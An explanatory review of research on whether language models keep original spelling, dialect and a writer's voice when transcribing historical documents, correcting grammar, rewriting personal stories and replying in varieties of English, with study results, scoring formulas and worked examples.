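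The more accurate model nevertheless changed "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ", while TrOCR's changes were mostly limited to joined letters, such as writing "Cæsar" as "Caesar". The paper gives examples of modernised words but doesn't count them separately, so such changes may be rare, although training on faithful transcripts did not eliminate them.

Models sometimes correct spelling even when the prompt tells them to preserve it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested 18 model configurations on 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Where a system accepted free-form instructions, the prompt told it to preserve spelling, accents, capitalization and punctuation. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, at 1.72%, but it corrected the misspelling "avejas" while keeping "permamentes" (for "permanentes").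 DocTR, a traditional OCR system, did not appear to correct spelling at all, but its median character error rate was 5.74%, and its misreadings also changed words.

Gardella and colleagues did not run the prompt without the preservation clause or count how many misspellings each model kept, so their study shows that the instruction can fail but not how much it helps. When letters were hard to read, a model called Surya often produced English words in Spanish documents, which suggests that models may not always default to the standard form of the language on the page.

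In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to repair transcripts of Spanish works about the Visigoths. The model similarly changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". The prompt asked for spelling corrections, so this was overcorrection rather than a failure to follow an instruction to copy the text exactly.

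Eighteenth-century Russian provides a clearer example of models moving away from the modern standard. Early in that century, Peter the Great introduced a simplified typeface, the Civil font, which dropped several letters used in medieval manuscripts. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) tested 12 models on pages from a collection of 1,029, taken from 428 books printed in this typeface. The basic prompt told the models to preserve the original Old Russian orthography. Many models made the spelling older than the original by inserting letters that the typeface had dropped. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files.

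The insertions followed patterns. For example, the models put the letter omega in prepositions and prefixes, and the letter little yus in the endings of reflexive verbs. Levchenko suggests that the models had learned from Russian texts of different periods, without labels for the period, and so treated any archaic letter as a sign of "old text". If so, they were writing what an old Russian book was likely to contain. A model asked to keep a writer's dialect could fail in the same way, by adding features that the writer never used.

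The same models also failed to preserve some old letters that were on the page. They often replaced "ï" with "i", and they kept between 77% (Claude 3.5) and 89% (Gemini 2.0) of the instances of the letter yat (ѣ). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall character error rate, at 3.4%, but its error rate on period-specific characters was 9.8%.

Every prompt in the study asked for the old spelling, so we cannot tell whether that request encouraged the insertions. Levchenko also tried a more detailed prompt in Russian, telling the models which letters to expect and that the older Church Slavonic ones were absent. This prompt lowered the average character error rate of several models by up to two percentage points, while a detailed English prompt sometimes raised it. Part of the benefit may have come from writing the prompt in Russian. Still, a user who knows which forms a text contains has good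 reason to name them in the prompt.

### How close a strong model can get

The best results for exact transcription come from the historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy, who tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Humphries described the test in his newsletter, Generative History, in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. They had the model transcribe 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in all, ten times each. They told it to work character by character and "retain spelling errors, grammar, syntax, capitalization, and punctuation".

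Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 1.67% and a word error rate of 4.42% when every difference counted as an error. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a word error rate of 9.03% on the same documents. Gemini's rates fell to 0.69% and 1.33% when the historians excluded punctuation, capitalization, formatting and text that was ambiguous or illegible. Humphries cites a 1980s study in which experienced typists had an average character error rate of 0.95% when copying typed pages, which are easier to read.

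The strict figures are more relevant to a preservation test, because a writer's capitals and commas can be as deliberate as the spelling. The more generous figures suit a historian who wants to know what a letter says. In 61% of its errors, Gemini replaced what was on the page with something more probable, usually by standardizing capitalization, punctuation or spelling. Humphries writes that the model avoids this 99% of the time, but he does not say how many misspelled words the documents contain, so the figure can't be read as a retention rate. The ten runs add little certainty, since the model gave almost the same transcript each time.

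Humphries and Leddy did not test a prompt without the request to retain errors, so the instruction's effect is unknown. They found that Gemini 3 Pro transcribed best at its minimum reasoning setting. Humphries suspects that longer reasoning leads a model to revise a correct first reading. Gardella and colleagues found a lower median error rate for Qwen 3.6 with reasoning than without it, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the model or the documents.

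A 2026 follow-up, Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, examined the remaining errors more closely. Gemini 3 Pro's transcript had 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting capitalization and punctuation. Humphries compared it with transcripts by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and checked the 374 places where either differed from it. He found 106 of the errors this way, and after he corrected them the word error rate was 0.33%, or 3.53% counting capitalization and punctuation.

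All three models made the same mistake in each of the remaining 33 words. About a third of these mistakes were corrected or modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". These spelling changes affected roughly one word in a thousand, although some of the errors caught by comparing the models may have been of the same kind. The comparison could not expose the remaining changes because all three models had produced the same, more likely spelling, so someone had to check the transcript against the original page to find them.

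## Correcting errors without changing anything else

In grammatical error correction, a system repairs the errors in a text, usually an essay by someone learning the language. Researchers have run competitions in this task for more than a decade. The task is the closest established test of a request like "fix the typing errors and leave the rest alone", because a system loses points for changing things that were already right. But the people who prepare the answers decide what was already right, usually by a single standard.

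### Reference corrections

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of grammatical error correction. In minimal-edit correction, the system makes only the changes needed to remove the errors. In fluency correction, it can also rephrase sentences until they sound like a native speaker's. Language models are good at fluency correction, and they tend to do it even when the task is minimal-edit correction, a problem known as overcorrection.

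Researchers score a system by comparing its edits with a reference, which is a set of corrections made by people. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), which describes a 2013 competition, explains how professional English instructors at the National University of Singapore produced one reference. They corrected learners' essays by hand, marking each error's start and end, its type and its replacement. In one example, the instructor inserted "the" before "past". A program can then check whether a system changed the same words in the same way.

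The reference corrections miss some errors, as Staruch and colleagues found by accident. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, only to remove stray spaces from the corrected sentences in three datasets, but it also made other changes in 6% to 8% of the sentences. The researchers reviewed 284 of these changed sentences from each dataset. In 72% to 81% of them, the change was necessary because the original annotators had missed an error, such as a repeated "and". In another 10% to 13%, the model failed to fix a mistake or introduced a new one.

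At least about 5% of the reference sentences therefore still contained an error. If test sets have similar gaps, systems lose points for some good corrections. The accident is also evidence about preservation, because a model given a purely mechanical task also corrected the language.

### Why a wrong change costs more than a missed error

Two measures describe a system's edits:

> precision = edits that match the reference ÷ all edits the system made

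> recall = edits that match the reference ÷ all edits in the reference

A system that overcorrects has low precision, and one that misses errors has low recall. The usual score, F0.5, combines the two:

> F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Replacing precision and recall with the underlying counts makes the penalties easier to see:

> F0.5 = 5 × correct edits ÷ (5 × correct edits + 4 × wrong edits + missed errors)

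In this form, a wrong edit counts four times as much as a missed error. Suppose an essay has ten errors. A cautious system that fixes five and makes one wrong edit scores 25/34, or 0.74. An eager system that fixes nine and makes five wrong edits scores 45/66, or 0.68. Each makes six mistakes, counting both missed errors and wrong edits, but the cautious system scores higher despite fixing far fewer errors. Staruch and colleagues explain that the benchmarks use learners' writing, and that researchers consider a wrong suggestion worse than a missed error.

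F0.5's emphasis on precision also suits someone who wants a text left alone, but the score doesn't measure retention. A retention rate is the share of the words the system should have kept that it actually kept. Precision is the share of the system's edits that are correct, so it also depends on how many real errors there were to find.

### Telling a model to make minimal edits

In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested how much a prompt can reduce overcorrection. They gave seven models the same 4,384 sentences, mostly from learners' essays, with several prompts. The plain prompt told the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The minimal-edit prompt told it to make the smallest possible edits, "preserve the original meaning and style" and avoid improving fluency. A longer version added eight worked examples and a list of 25 error types.

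The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns, calculated from precision and recall, give the number of matching and non-matching edits per 100 errors in the reference.

| Prompt | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F0.5 | Matching edits | Non-matching edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 | 51 | 38 |
| Minimal-edit | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 31 | 13 |
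| Minimal-edit, with examples and error types | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 | 41 | 21 |

The minimal-edit prompt cut non-matching edits by about two-thirds, but it also cut matching edits by 40%, so the F0.5 score hardly changed. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, non-matching edits similarly fell from 57 to 21 and matching edits from 47 to 28. The instruction makes models leave more text alone, partly because they miss more errors.

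The prompt with the examples and error types had the highest F0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 made 21 non-matching edits per 100 errors with it, compared with 13 under the shorter minimal-edit prompt. A writer who cares more about keeping a dialect than about catching every typing error should prefer the shorter prompt. Non-matching edits include overcorrections, but also failed attempts to fix real errors and good corrections that the annotators did not make.

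Karpo and Chernodub then used Claude Opus 4.6 to help refine the prompts, trying about a hundred versions for each of four models. The final prompt for Google's Gemini models listed what to fix and what to leave alone, and gave five examples, one of which needed no edit. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82.3% precision on the test set of BEA-2019, a widely used benchmark, up from about 53% with the plain prompt. Nearly one edit in five still did not match the reference. The model's F0.5 was 78.3, just below the 78.7 that Staruch and colleagues achieved by training a model specifically for the task.

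A prompt that makes one model careful can stop another from correcting errors. When the researchers gave the refined prompt to Qwen3-8B, recall fell to 6.8%, meaning the model fixed very few of the errors.

Models also left more sentences unchanged when they received many at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. Precision rose and recall fell. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, leaving less for stylistic changes, but they did not test this. They also shuffled the sentences, so the effect may differ in a continuous document, where each sentence gives the model evidence about the writer's style.

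The choice of training data has a similar effect. Staruch and colleagues trained one copy of Google's Gemma 2 only on sentences with errors, and another on a mixture that included correct sentences to be returned unchanged. The second copy had a precision of 69.0%, compared with 60.7% for the first, and its recall was less than two points lower. Apparently, a model also needs examples of correct sentences left unchanged to learn when not to edit.

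### Keeping only the edits a model repeats

Another way to reduce overcorrection is to ask for the same correction several times and keep only the edits that recur. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had a model produce eight corrected versions of each sentence. A program counted how often each edit appeared, then applied to the original sentence only the edits that appeared at least a set number of times.

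The table compares this method with ordinary decoding, in which the model writes one version and always picks the most probable token. CWEB-G is a collection of website text with few errors.

| Model and test | Precision, ordinary → voting (%) | Recall, ordinary → voting (%) | F0.5, ordinary → voting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, BEA-2019 | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, BEA-2019 | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
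| Gemma 2 9B, CWEB-G | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CWEB-G | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |

By these figures, Qwen3-8B's non-matching edits on BEA-2019 fell from 52 to 19 per 100 errors, while its matching edits fell only from 63 to 54. That is a better trade-off than the same model achieved with the minimal-edit prompt, although the two studies used different sentences and starting prompts. Some of the improvement came from deleting irrelevant text that the models had added after their answers, which has little to do with overcorrection.

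With ordinary decoding, about seven in ten of Gemma 2's edits to the website text did not match the reference, compared with about four in ten on the BEA-2019 essays. When a text has few errors, unnecessary edits make up a larger share of the total. A careful writer who asks a model like this to find one or two typing errors in a long text is therefore likely to get mostly unwanted changes.

Voting depends on the assumption that a model makes real corrections consistently and unnecessary ones at random. Goto and colleagues found that edits with more votes tended to be more precise. But standardization may be an exception, because a model could make the same unwanted change in every version, and then no voting threshold would remove it. One of their examples suggests this problem. A learner had written "when the semester start" and "travelling", with the British double "l". Llama 3.1 8B corrected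 "start" to "starts" but also changed "travelling" to "traveling". The American spelling remained when an edit needed four votes out of eight, and disappeared only when the researchers raised the threshold to seven.

### Student essays and a misleading label

The benchmarks so far score single sentences, but Abdulhai and colleagues had three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) revise 86 whole student essays. Two of their five instructions, labelled "minimal" and "grammar", appear to test whether a model can limit its edits.

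The "minimal" label is misleading. Abdulhai and colleagues describe that condition as making only necessary corrections, but their appendix gives the prompt as "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that rewrote the essay was following the prompt. The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", was much closer to a request for correction, although it did not forbid other changes.

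The researchers measured how far each essay's meaning shifted using embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. With an embedding program called MiniLM and no expert comments in the prompt, the grammar instruction produced a shift of 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini. The "minimal" instruction produced shifts of 0.347 and 0.240. The word "rewrite" therefore led to shifts five to nine times as large.

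In the main comparison, the models also received the same expert comments as the students. Given these comments and the "minimal" instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted the essays by 0.225, GPT-5-mini by 0.294 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.312. The students' own revisions shifted their essays less and in more varied directions. The models' revisions contained 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

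The comments affected the grammar edits too. Measured with a second embedding program, whose distances are not comparable with MiniLM's, the grammar shifts were 0.010 to 0.013 without comments and 0.033 to 0.042 with them. This is unsurprising because the comments were not limited to grammar, so the figures without comments are the better guide to what a grammar instruction does on its own.

Small average shifts can hide serious changes. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for them. Under the grammar instruction, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and removed "perhaps". Embeddings are even less suited to detecting spelling changes, because a model could turn every "centre" into "center" without changing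 the essay's meaning.

### When the reference counts dialect as an error

All scores based on precision and recall depend on what the annotators considered an error. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that grammatical errors are hard to define and that, in practice, the annotated data define the task. If the annotators correct a dialect form, a system has to correct it too to get full marks.

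Correcting a sentence in African American English can change its meaning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes the dialect as systematic and rule-governed, and gives the example "he be walking to school". The unchanging "be" marks a habit, so replacing it with "is" would make the sentence about what he is doing now. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other features that have their own grammatical roles, including "ain't" and negative concord, the use of two negative words for a single negation.

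Consider this invented sentence, which contains all three features and one typing error:

> He be walking to school evry day and he ain't never late.

An annotator who corrects towards standard English might write "He walks to school every day and he is never late." That takes three edits: "be walking" to "walks", "evry" to "every" and "ain't" to "is". An annotator who accepts the dialect would make only one, correcting "evry". Suppose one model produces exactly the first version and another produces exactly the second. Their F0.5 scores depend entirely on which annotator wrote the reference:

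| Model's output | Score with the standard reference | Score with the dialect reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standardizes the dialect and fixes the typing error | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Keeps the dialect and fixes the typing error | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With the standard reference, the model that erased the dialect gets a perfect score. The model that kept it missed two "errors" but made no wrong edits, so it still gets 0.71. With the dialect reference, the standardizing model's score falls to 0.38 because it made two wrong edits, and F0.5 weighs a wrong edit four times as much as a missed error. F0.5 therefore penalizes standardization heavily only when the annotators have recognised the dialect as correct.

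The existing benchmarks rarely test this, because they consist mostly of learners' essays, in which annotators treat departures from the standard as mistakes. The instructors in Singapore corrected missing articles, but speakers of Singaporean English sometimes leave articles out, so some of the "errors" may have been features of the students' own variety. A model that added an article to the Nairobi writer's "having party" would be applying the same rule.

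Prompts can contain the same assumption. Karpo and Chernodub's longer minimal-edit prompt includes an instruction to preserve the writer's style, but it also lists missing articles as errors and gives changing "color" to "colour" as an example of a spelling correction. It could lead a model to change an American writer's spelling to British, the opposite of what happened to "travelling". A user who wants regional spelling left alone should name the variety, because "fix the spelling" does not specify which dictionary to use.

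### Correction tools on other varieties of English

Few studies have tested correction tools on text in which dialect features are known to be intentional or normal for the variety. *A Corpus-Based Morphosyntactic Analysis of Grammarly-Corrected Philippine English Tweets* (2026) examined Grammarly's corrections to 160 tweets from eight cities in the southern Philippines. Grammarly's most frequent suggestions included adding articles, adding or deleting prepositions and standardizing spelling. The paper classifies many of them as false positives, cases where Grammarly flagged normal Philippine English as wrong. The sample is small, and some of the flagged forms may have been abbreviations or slips, since tweets are informal in any variety.

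Grammarly lets users choose American, British, Canadian, Australian or Indian English, and the choice affects some grammar and punctuation rules as well as spelling. It has no setting for Philippine, Kenyan, Singaporean or African American English, so people who write in these varieties have to choose a different one. Users of a chat assistant can describe any variety in the prompt, but the correction benchmarks do not measure whether that works.

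*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* offers some evidence about which dialect features are most at risk. It gave six open models the beginning of a tweet and tested which of two continuations they preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the tweets, clause-level features, especially negative concord, were associated with the strongest preference for standard English. The result does not measure how often models overcorrect, because they were choosing continuations rather than correcting text. It does suggest that tests should include many sentences with negative concord, such as "he ain't never late".

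In a study of Black Americans' experiences with AI writing tools, participants found corrections of African American English hurtful and alienating (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The four-to-one weighting in F0.5 was designed for learners, who may pick up a bad habit from a wrong suggestion. It could also serve dialect writers if speakers of the dialect wrote the reference corrections, fixing typing errors and leaving the dialect unchanged. Testers could then run the same sentences with and without an instruction to preserve the dialect, and use the existing scoring software to see whether the instruction prevented wrong edits or merely made the model miss more typing errors.

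## Rewriting a text while keeping the writer's voice

Researchers count how often habits such as contractions and short sentences appear before and after a rewrite, and compare the results with and without a request to keep the writer's voice. They can't just check whether each nonstandard form is still there, because a rewrite can legitimately drop a form along with the sentence that contained it.

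### Three hundred stories and three prompts

The most direct test is *Voice Under Revision*, by Tom van Nuenen of the University of California, Berkeley. In March 2026, van Nuenen gave 300 first-person stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken stories. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, which made 2,700 rewrites:

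- Generic: "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
- Voice-preserving: "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."
- Rewrite-only: "Please rewrite the following story."

Van Nuenen then measured 13 markers of style. They include the length of words and sentences and the frequency of commas, dashes, contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words. Others, taken from research on identifying authors, include the share of function words (grammatical words like "the" and "of") and several measures of how varied the vocabulary is.

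Under the generic prompt, all three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31%, first-person pronouns by 9% and the share of function words by 8%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. GPT-5.4 changed one writer's "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" and corrected "reoccurring" to "recurring".

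### Cohen's d

To combine markers with different units, van Nuenen converted each change into Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

> *d* = (average in the rewrites − average in the originals) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a set of stories averages four contractions per 100 words, with a standard deviation of two. If the rewrites average three, *d* is −0.5. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calls these values arbitrary and advises against applying them rigidly.

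The result also depends on which standard deviation is used. The pooled version divides by the standard deviation of the texts, as in the example, while the paired version divides by the standard deviation of the changes from each original to its rewrite. If nearly every story lost about one contraction, so that the changes had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the paired *d* would be −2 for the same average loss.

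*Voice Under Revision* uses the paired version of *d* for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words, and the pooled version for the other ten markers. The paired version gives a larger effect when a change is more consistent from story to story, so *d* was −0.57 for pronouns and −0.48 for contractions, even though pronouns fell by only 9% and contractions by 31%. Averaging *d* across all 13 markers mixes two scales, so the averages are more useful for comparing prompts than for judging how different a rewrite would look to a reader.

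### How much the request for voice helped

The table gives the average size of *d* across the 13 markers, ignoring whether each marker rose or fell.

| Model | Generic | Voice-preserving | Reduction, generic to voice-preserving | Rewrite-only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% | 1.57 |
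| Average | 1.11 | 0.76 | 32% | 1.16 |

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but 85% of the markers still moved in the same direction as under the generic prompt.

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. When asked to preserve only meaning, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less (0.60) than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) did when told to keep the author's voice.

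The 32% reduction resembles the share of the gap closed, because a rewrite that left every marker unchanged would have a *d* of zero. But zero is the wrong target when someone wants a story improved, because even a careful human editor would split some run-on sentences and so change some of the markers. Unlike Abdulhai and colleagues, van Nuenen had no human revisions for comparison, so we don't know how much of the remaining 0.76 was unnecessary.

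### The habits that survived

The instruction to preserve the writer's voice reduced the effects of rewriting on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but reduced those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. One measure of vocabulary diversity still rose by 35% with this instruction, compared with 53% under the generic prompt.

The average change in contraction use nearly disappeared, with *d* going from about −0.5 to about zero. GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more contractions than the originals had, so Gemini was presumably still removing some.

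Van Nuenen also measured five features of how narrators present events, separately from the 13 markers:

| Feature | *d*, generic | *d*, voice-preserving | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clauses describing actions or perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 | 97% |
| Abstract nouns, such as "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 | 76% |
| Hindsight phrases, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 | 33% |
| First-person actions, such as "I walked" | −0.29 | −0.20 | 31% |
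| Causal words, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 | 17% |

From these results, van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The results for emotion words, abstract nouns and pronouns fit this, but two others don't. The instruction almost completely stopped the models from removing clauses about actions, and the models kept adding hindsight phrases despite it.

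Part of the pattern may come from the prompt's wording. Van Nuenen asked the models to preserve "emotional tone" as well as voice, which could explain why the prompt worked so well for emotion words. Contractions are also an obvious sign of informal writing, so a model might associate them with voice more readily than it does the frequency of "the". If so, naming a habit in the prompt should preserve it better than asking for voice in general, but van Nuenen did not test a prompt that named specific habits.

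### When the instruction produces embellishment

In one case, the instruction to preserve voice led to a more literary story. The writer noticed that a stranger on an online server had changed their name to "disgusting trash", got worried and messaged them to ask if they were okay. The original is plain and a little breathless, and ends with an exclamation mark.

Under the voice-preserving prompt, Claude replaced the worry with "Something inside me shifted" and added a reflection on caring about strangers: "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." It changed the writer's "purest form of happiness" to a feeling that was "genuinely, quietly happy" and added a sentence about how such happiness settles over a person. These changes make the narrator sound like someone who writes personal essays. Van Nuenen interprets them as Claude treating the instruction as permission to make the voice more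 expressive.

Claude also changed the writer's "realised", the normal British spelling, to "realize", although nothing in the request called for American spelling. Van Nuenen does not discuss this change, and none of the 13 markers would detect it.

Van Nuenen chose this story because the changes were large, so it can't show how often models embellish. On average, the voice-preserving prompt reduced the models' additions. But the example shows that a model can follow the instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, and a writer who trusted the prompt might not check for that.

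### What the prompts can and cannot isolate

The voice-preserving prompt still told the models to "improve" the story, which may have led them to make changes. The rewrite-only prompt provides partial evidence against this explanation, because the models changed the stories just as much without being told to improve them (1.16 compared with 1.11). However, "rewrite" also invites changes, and van Nuenen did not combine it with a request to preserve voice.

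The voice-preserving prompt replaced the generic prompt's request to preserve meaning with a request to preserve voice and emotional tone, when it could have included both. This might have given Claude more freedom to invent thoughts for the narrator. Van Nuenen also used only one wording for each condition. Repeated runs on 50 of the stories gave fairly consistent results, but they didn't test whether another wording would have worked better.

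A request to keep the writer's "voice" is also vague. One writer might want their dialect and spelling kept, while another might want their humour kept but their spelling corrected. Because the request didn't specify which habits to keep, a model's failure to keep a particular one is weaker evidence that it ignored an instruction than changing "centre" after the user has said "do not change my spelling".

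The markers are not dialect features either, and some could mislead. If a model changed the Nairobi writer's "having party" to the standard "having a party", the share of function words would rise. If it also removed function words elsewhere, as these models tended to do, the two changes would partly cancel out, and the marker would make it look as if the model had kept the writer's grammar.

### Rewrites that resemble one another

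Averages can hide the loss of individual voices. For example, one writer may use six contractions per 100 words and another none. If a model rewrites both texts to have three, the average stays the same and *d* is zero, even though neither text keeps its writer's habit.

Under the generic prompt, GPT-5.4 used fewer contractions than the originals in the transcripts of spoken stories and slightly more in the written recollections. Opposite changes like these can cancel out in an average, so the near-zero average change under the voice-preserving prompt is weak evidence that the rewrites preserved each writer's use of contractions.

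Van Nuenen measured this kind of convergence by comparing how much 58 features of style varied among the originals and among the rewrites. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78% of the features under the generic prompt and on 95% under the voice-preserving prompt. The median reduction in variance also grew, from 26% to 34%. On an overall measure of how spread out the texts were, GPT-5.4's rewrites converged about equally under both prompts, and Gemini's converged slightly more under the voice-preserving prompt. So the instruction kept the stories closer to the originals on average, but it did not make any model's rewrites less alike.

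Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues found a similar loss of variation with older models in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, such as how many words occur only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are. Rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21% to 50% in the main results, while the meaning stayed close to the original by an embedding measure.

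The researchers wrote twelve prompts for changes ranging from better grammar to a more academic style. None included an instruction to keep the writer's style, so the study measured only default behavior, not the effect of such an instruction. The default depended on the request. When GPT-3.5 rewrote Reddit stories, the variance fell by about 42% under the prompts for fluency and for smooth transitions, but by only 18% under the prompt for academic style.

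That comparison also shows a limit of the measure. A Reddit story rewritten in academic prose has surely lost more of its writer's voice than one given smoother transitions. If a model makes every story more formal by a similar amount, the differences in complexity between them can remain even though every writer's voice is lost.

The loss of variation was also not universal. The variance rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific abstracts, though not by a statistically significant amount, and it hardly changed when GPT-3.5 rephrased a set of student essays. Sourati and colleagues overstate the consistency of these results when they call the effect insensitive to the exact form of the prompt.

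The study's rewriting models were all more than two years old when the journal published it, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. The general pattern also appeared in later models, though. The old models sharply reduced pronouns and conversational words like "yeah" and "um", and the models in van Nuenen (2026) also removed first-person pronouns and made texts more alike.

### Whether the writer is still recognisable

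Another way to test whether a voice has survived is to check whether a program can still identify the writer. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, did this for 50 bloggers using LUAR, a program that learns each author's style from earlier posts and then picks the most likely author of a new one. LUAR identified the right blogger for 81.5% of the original posts, but for only 15% after a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

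Malik and Awan also told the model to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice. With this prompt, a simpler program that relies on short sequences of letters and words lost less of its ability to recognise the authors, but LUAR still lost most of its ability. They give no exact figure for this prompt. The effect of the instruction is also hard to isolate, because they requested a professional tone in the other prompt. Heavy rewriting by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash made the bloggers almost as hard to identify, so the loss under that prompt was not just due to using a very small model.

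Correcting the posts with a conventional grammar-correction program lowered LUAR's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite. A writer who mainly wants mistakes fixed is therefore better off asking for corrections than for a rewrite, even one with a request to preserve voice.

Editing a model's draft by hand doesn't fully restore a writer's voice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited text written by a language model until it suited their style. Their edits brought it closer to their own unassisted writing, with an effect size of 0.55 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*. Yet the edited text still resembled the model's writing much more than their own, with a difference of 1.43 on the same scale. Participants often felt the result represented their style anyway. They may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or the program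 comparing the texts may have given weight to habits the participants did not consider part of their voice.

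## Writing new text in a requested dialect, spelling or style

New text has no original to preserve, so testers measure controllability, which is how far an instruction can move the model from its default to the requested variety. They score the output by counting features of that variety or running a classifier, then compare the score with that of text the model writes when the prompt doesn't request a variety.

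### Replies to letters in ten Englishes

The best-known study of how models reply by default is from 2024 and tested a model that is now old. Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and asked it to reply. They then counted ten features of each variety, such as "flat" for "apartment" in British English. The replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages for standard American English and 72% for standard British English, but only 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian and 10% for Kenyan. For Irish, African American, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English, the figure was between 2% and 4%. Nineteen of the Kenyan messages left out an article, as the Nairobi writer does in "having party", but only one reply did.

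The high British score is misleading. Nine of the ten British features appeared in both a message and its reply, but eight of those nine are also normal in American English, so a model could score well on British English by writing ordinary American English. Spelling is a clearer measure. Recognisably British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages and about 5% of the replies.

Most of the features that survived from the other varieties were words that GPT-3.5 repeated from the message. It sometimes changed even these, for example turning a Kenyan writer's "nyawa-choma" into "nyama choma", the usual name for grilled meat.

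Fleisig and colleagues then told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style and tone of each message, and native speakers rated the replies. They rated GPT-3.5's replies 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse in comprehension than its replies without the instruction. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but the raters found them 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian was glad that the chatbot responded "like people like me".

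GPT-4's imitations scored higher for stereotyping than GPT-3.5's, by 39% for the two standard varieties and by 14% for the other eight. The study included no GPT-4 replies without the instruction to imitate, so it can't show how much of the increase came from that instruction. The researchers counted dialect features only in the default replies, so it is unclear whether the imitations had too many features or the wrong ones.

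### Whether a reply should mirror its reader

The first experiment did not ask GPT-3.5 to answer Scottish English in Scottish English, and few people would expect an American friend to do so unasked. The model's low scores therefore reflect its default behavior and are not evidence that it disobeys instructions.

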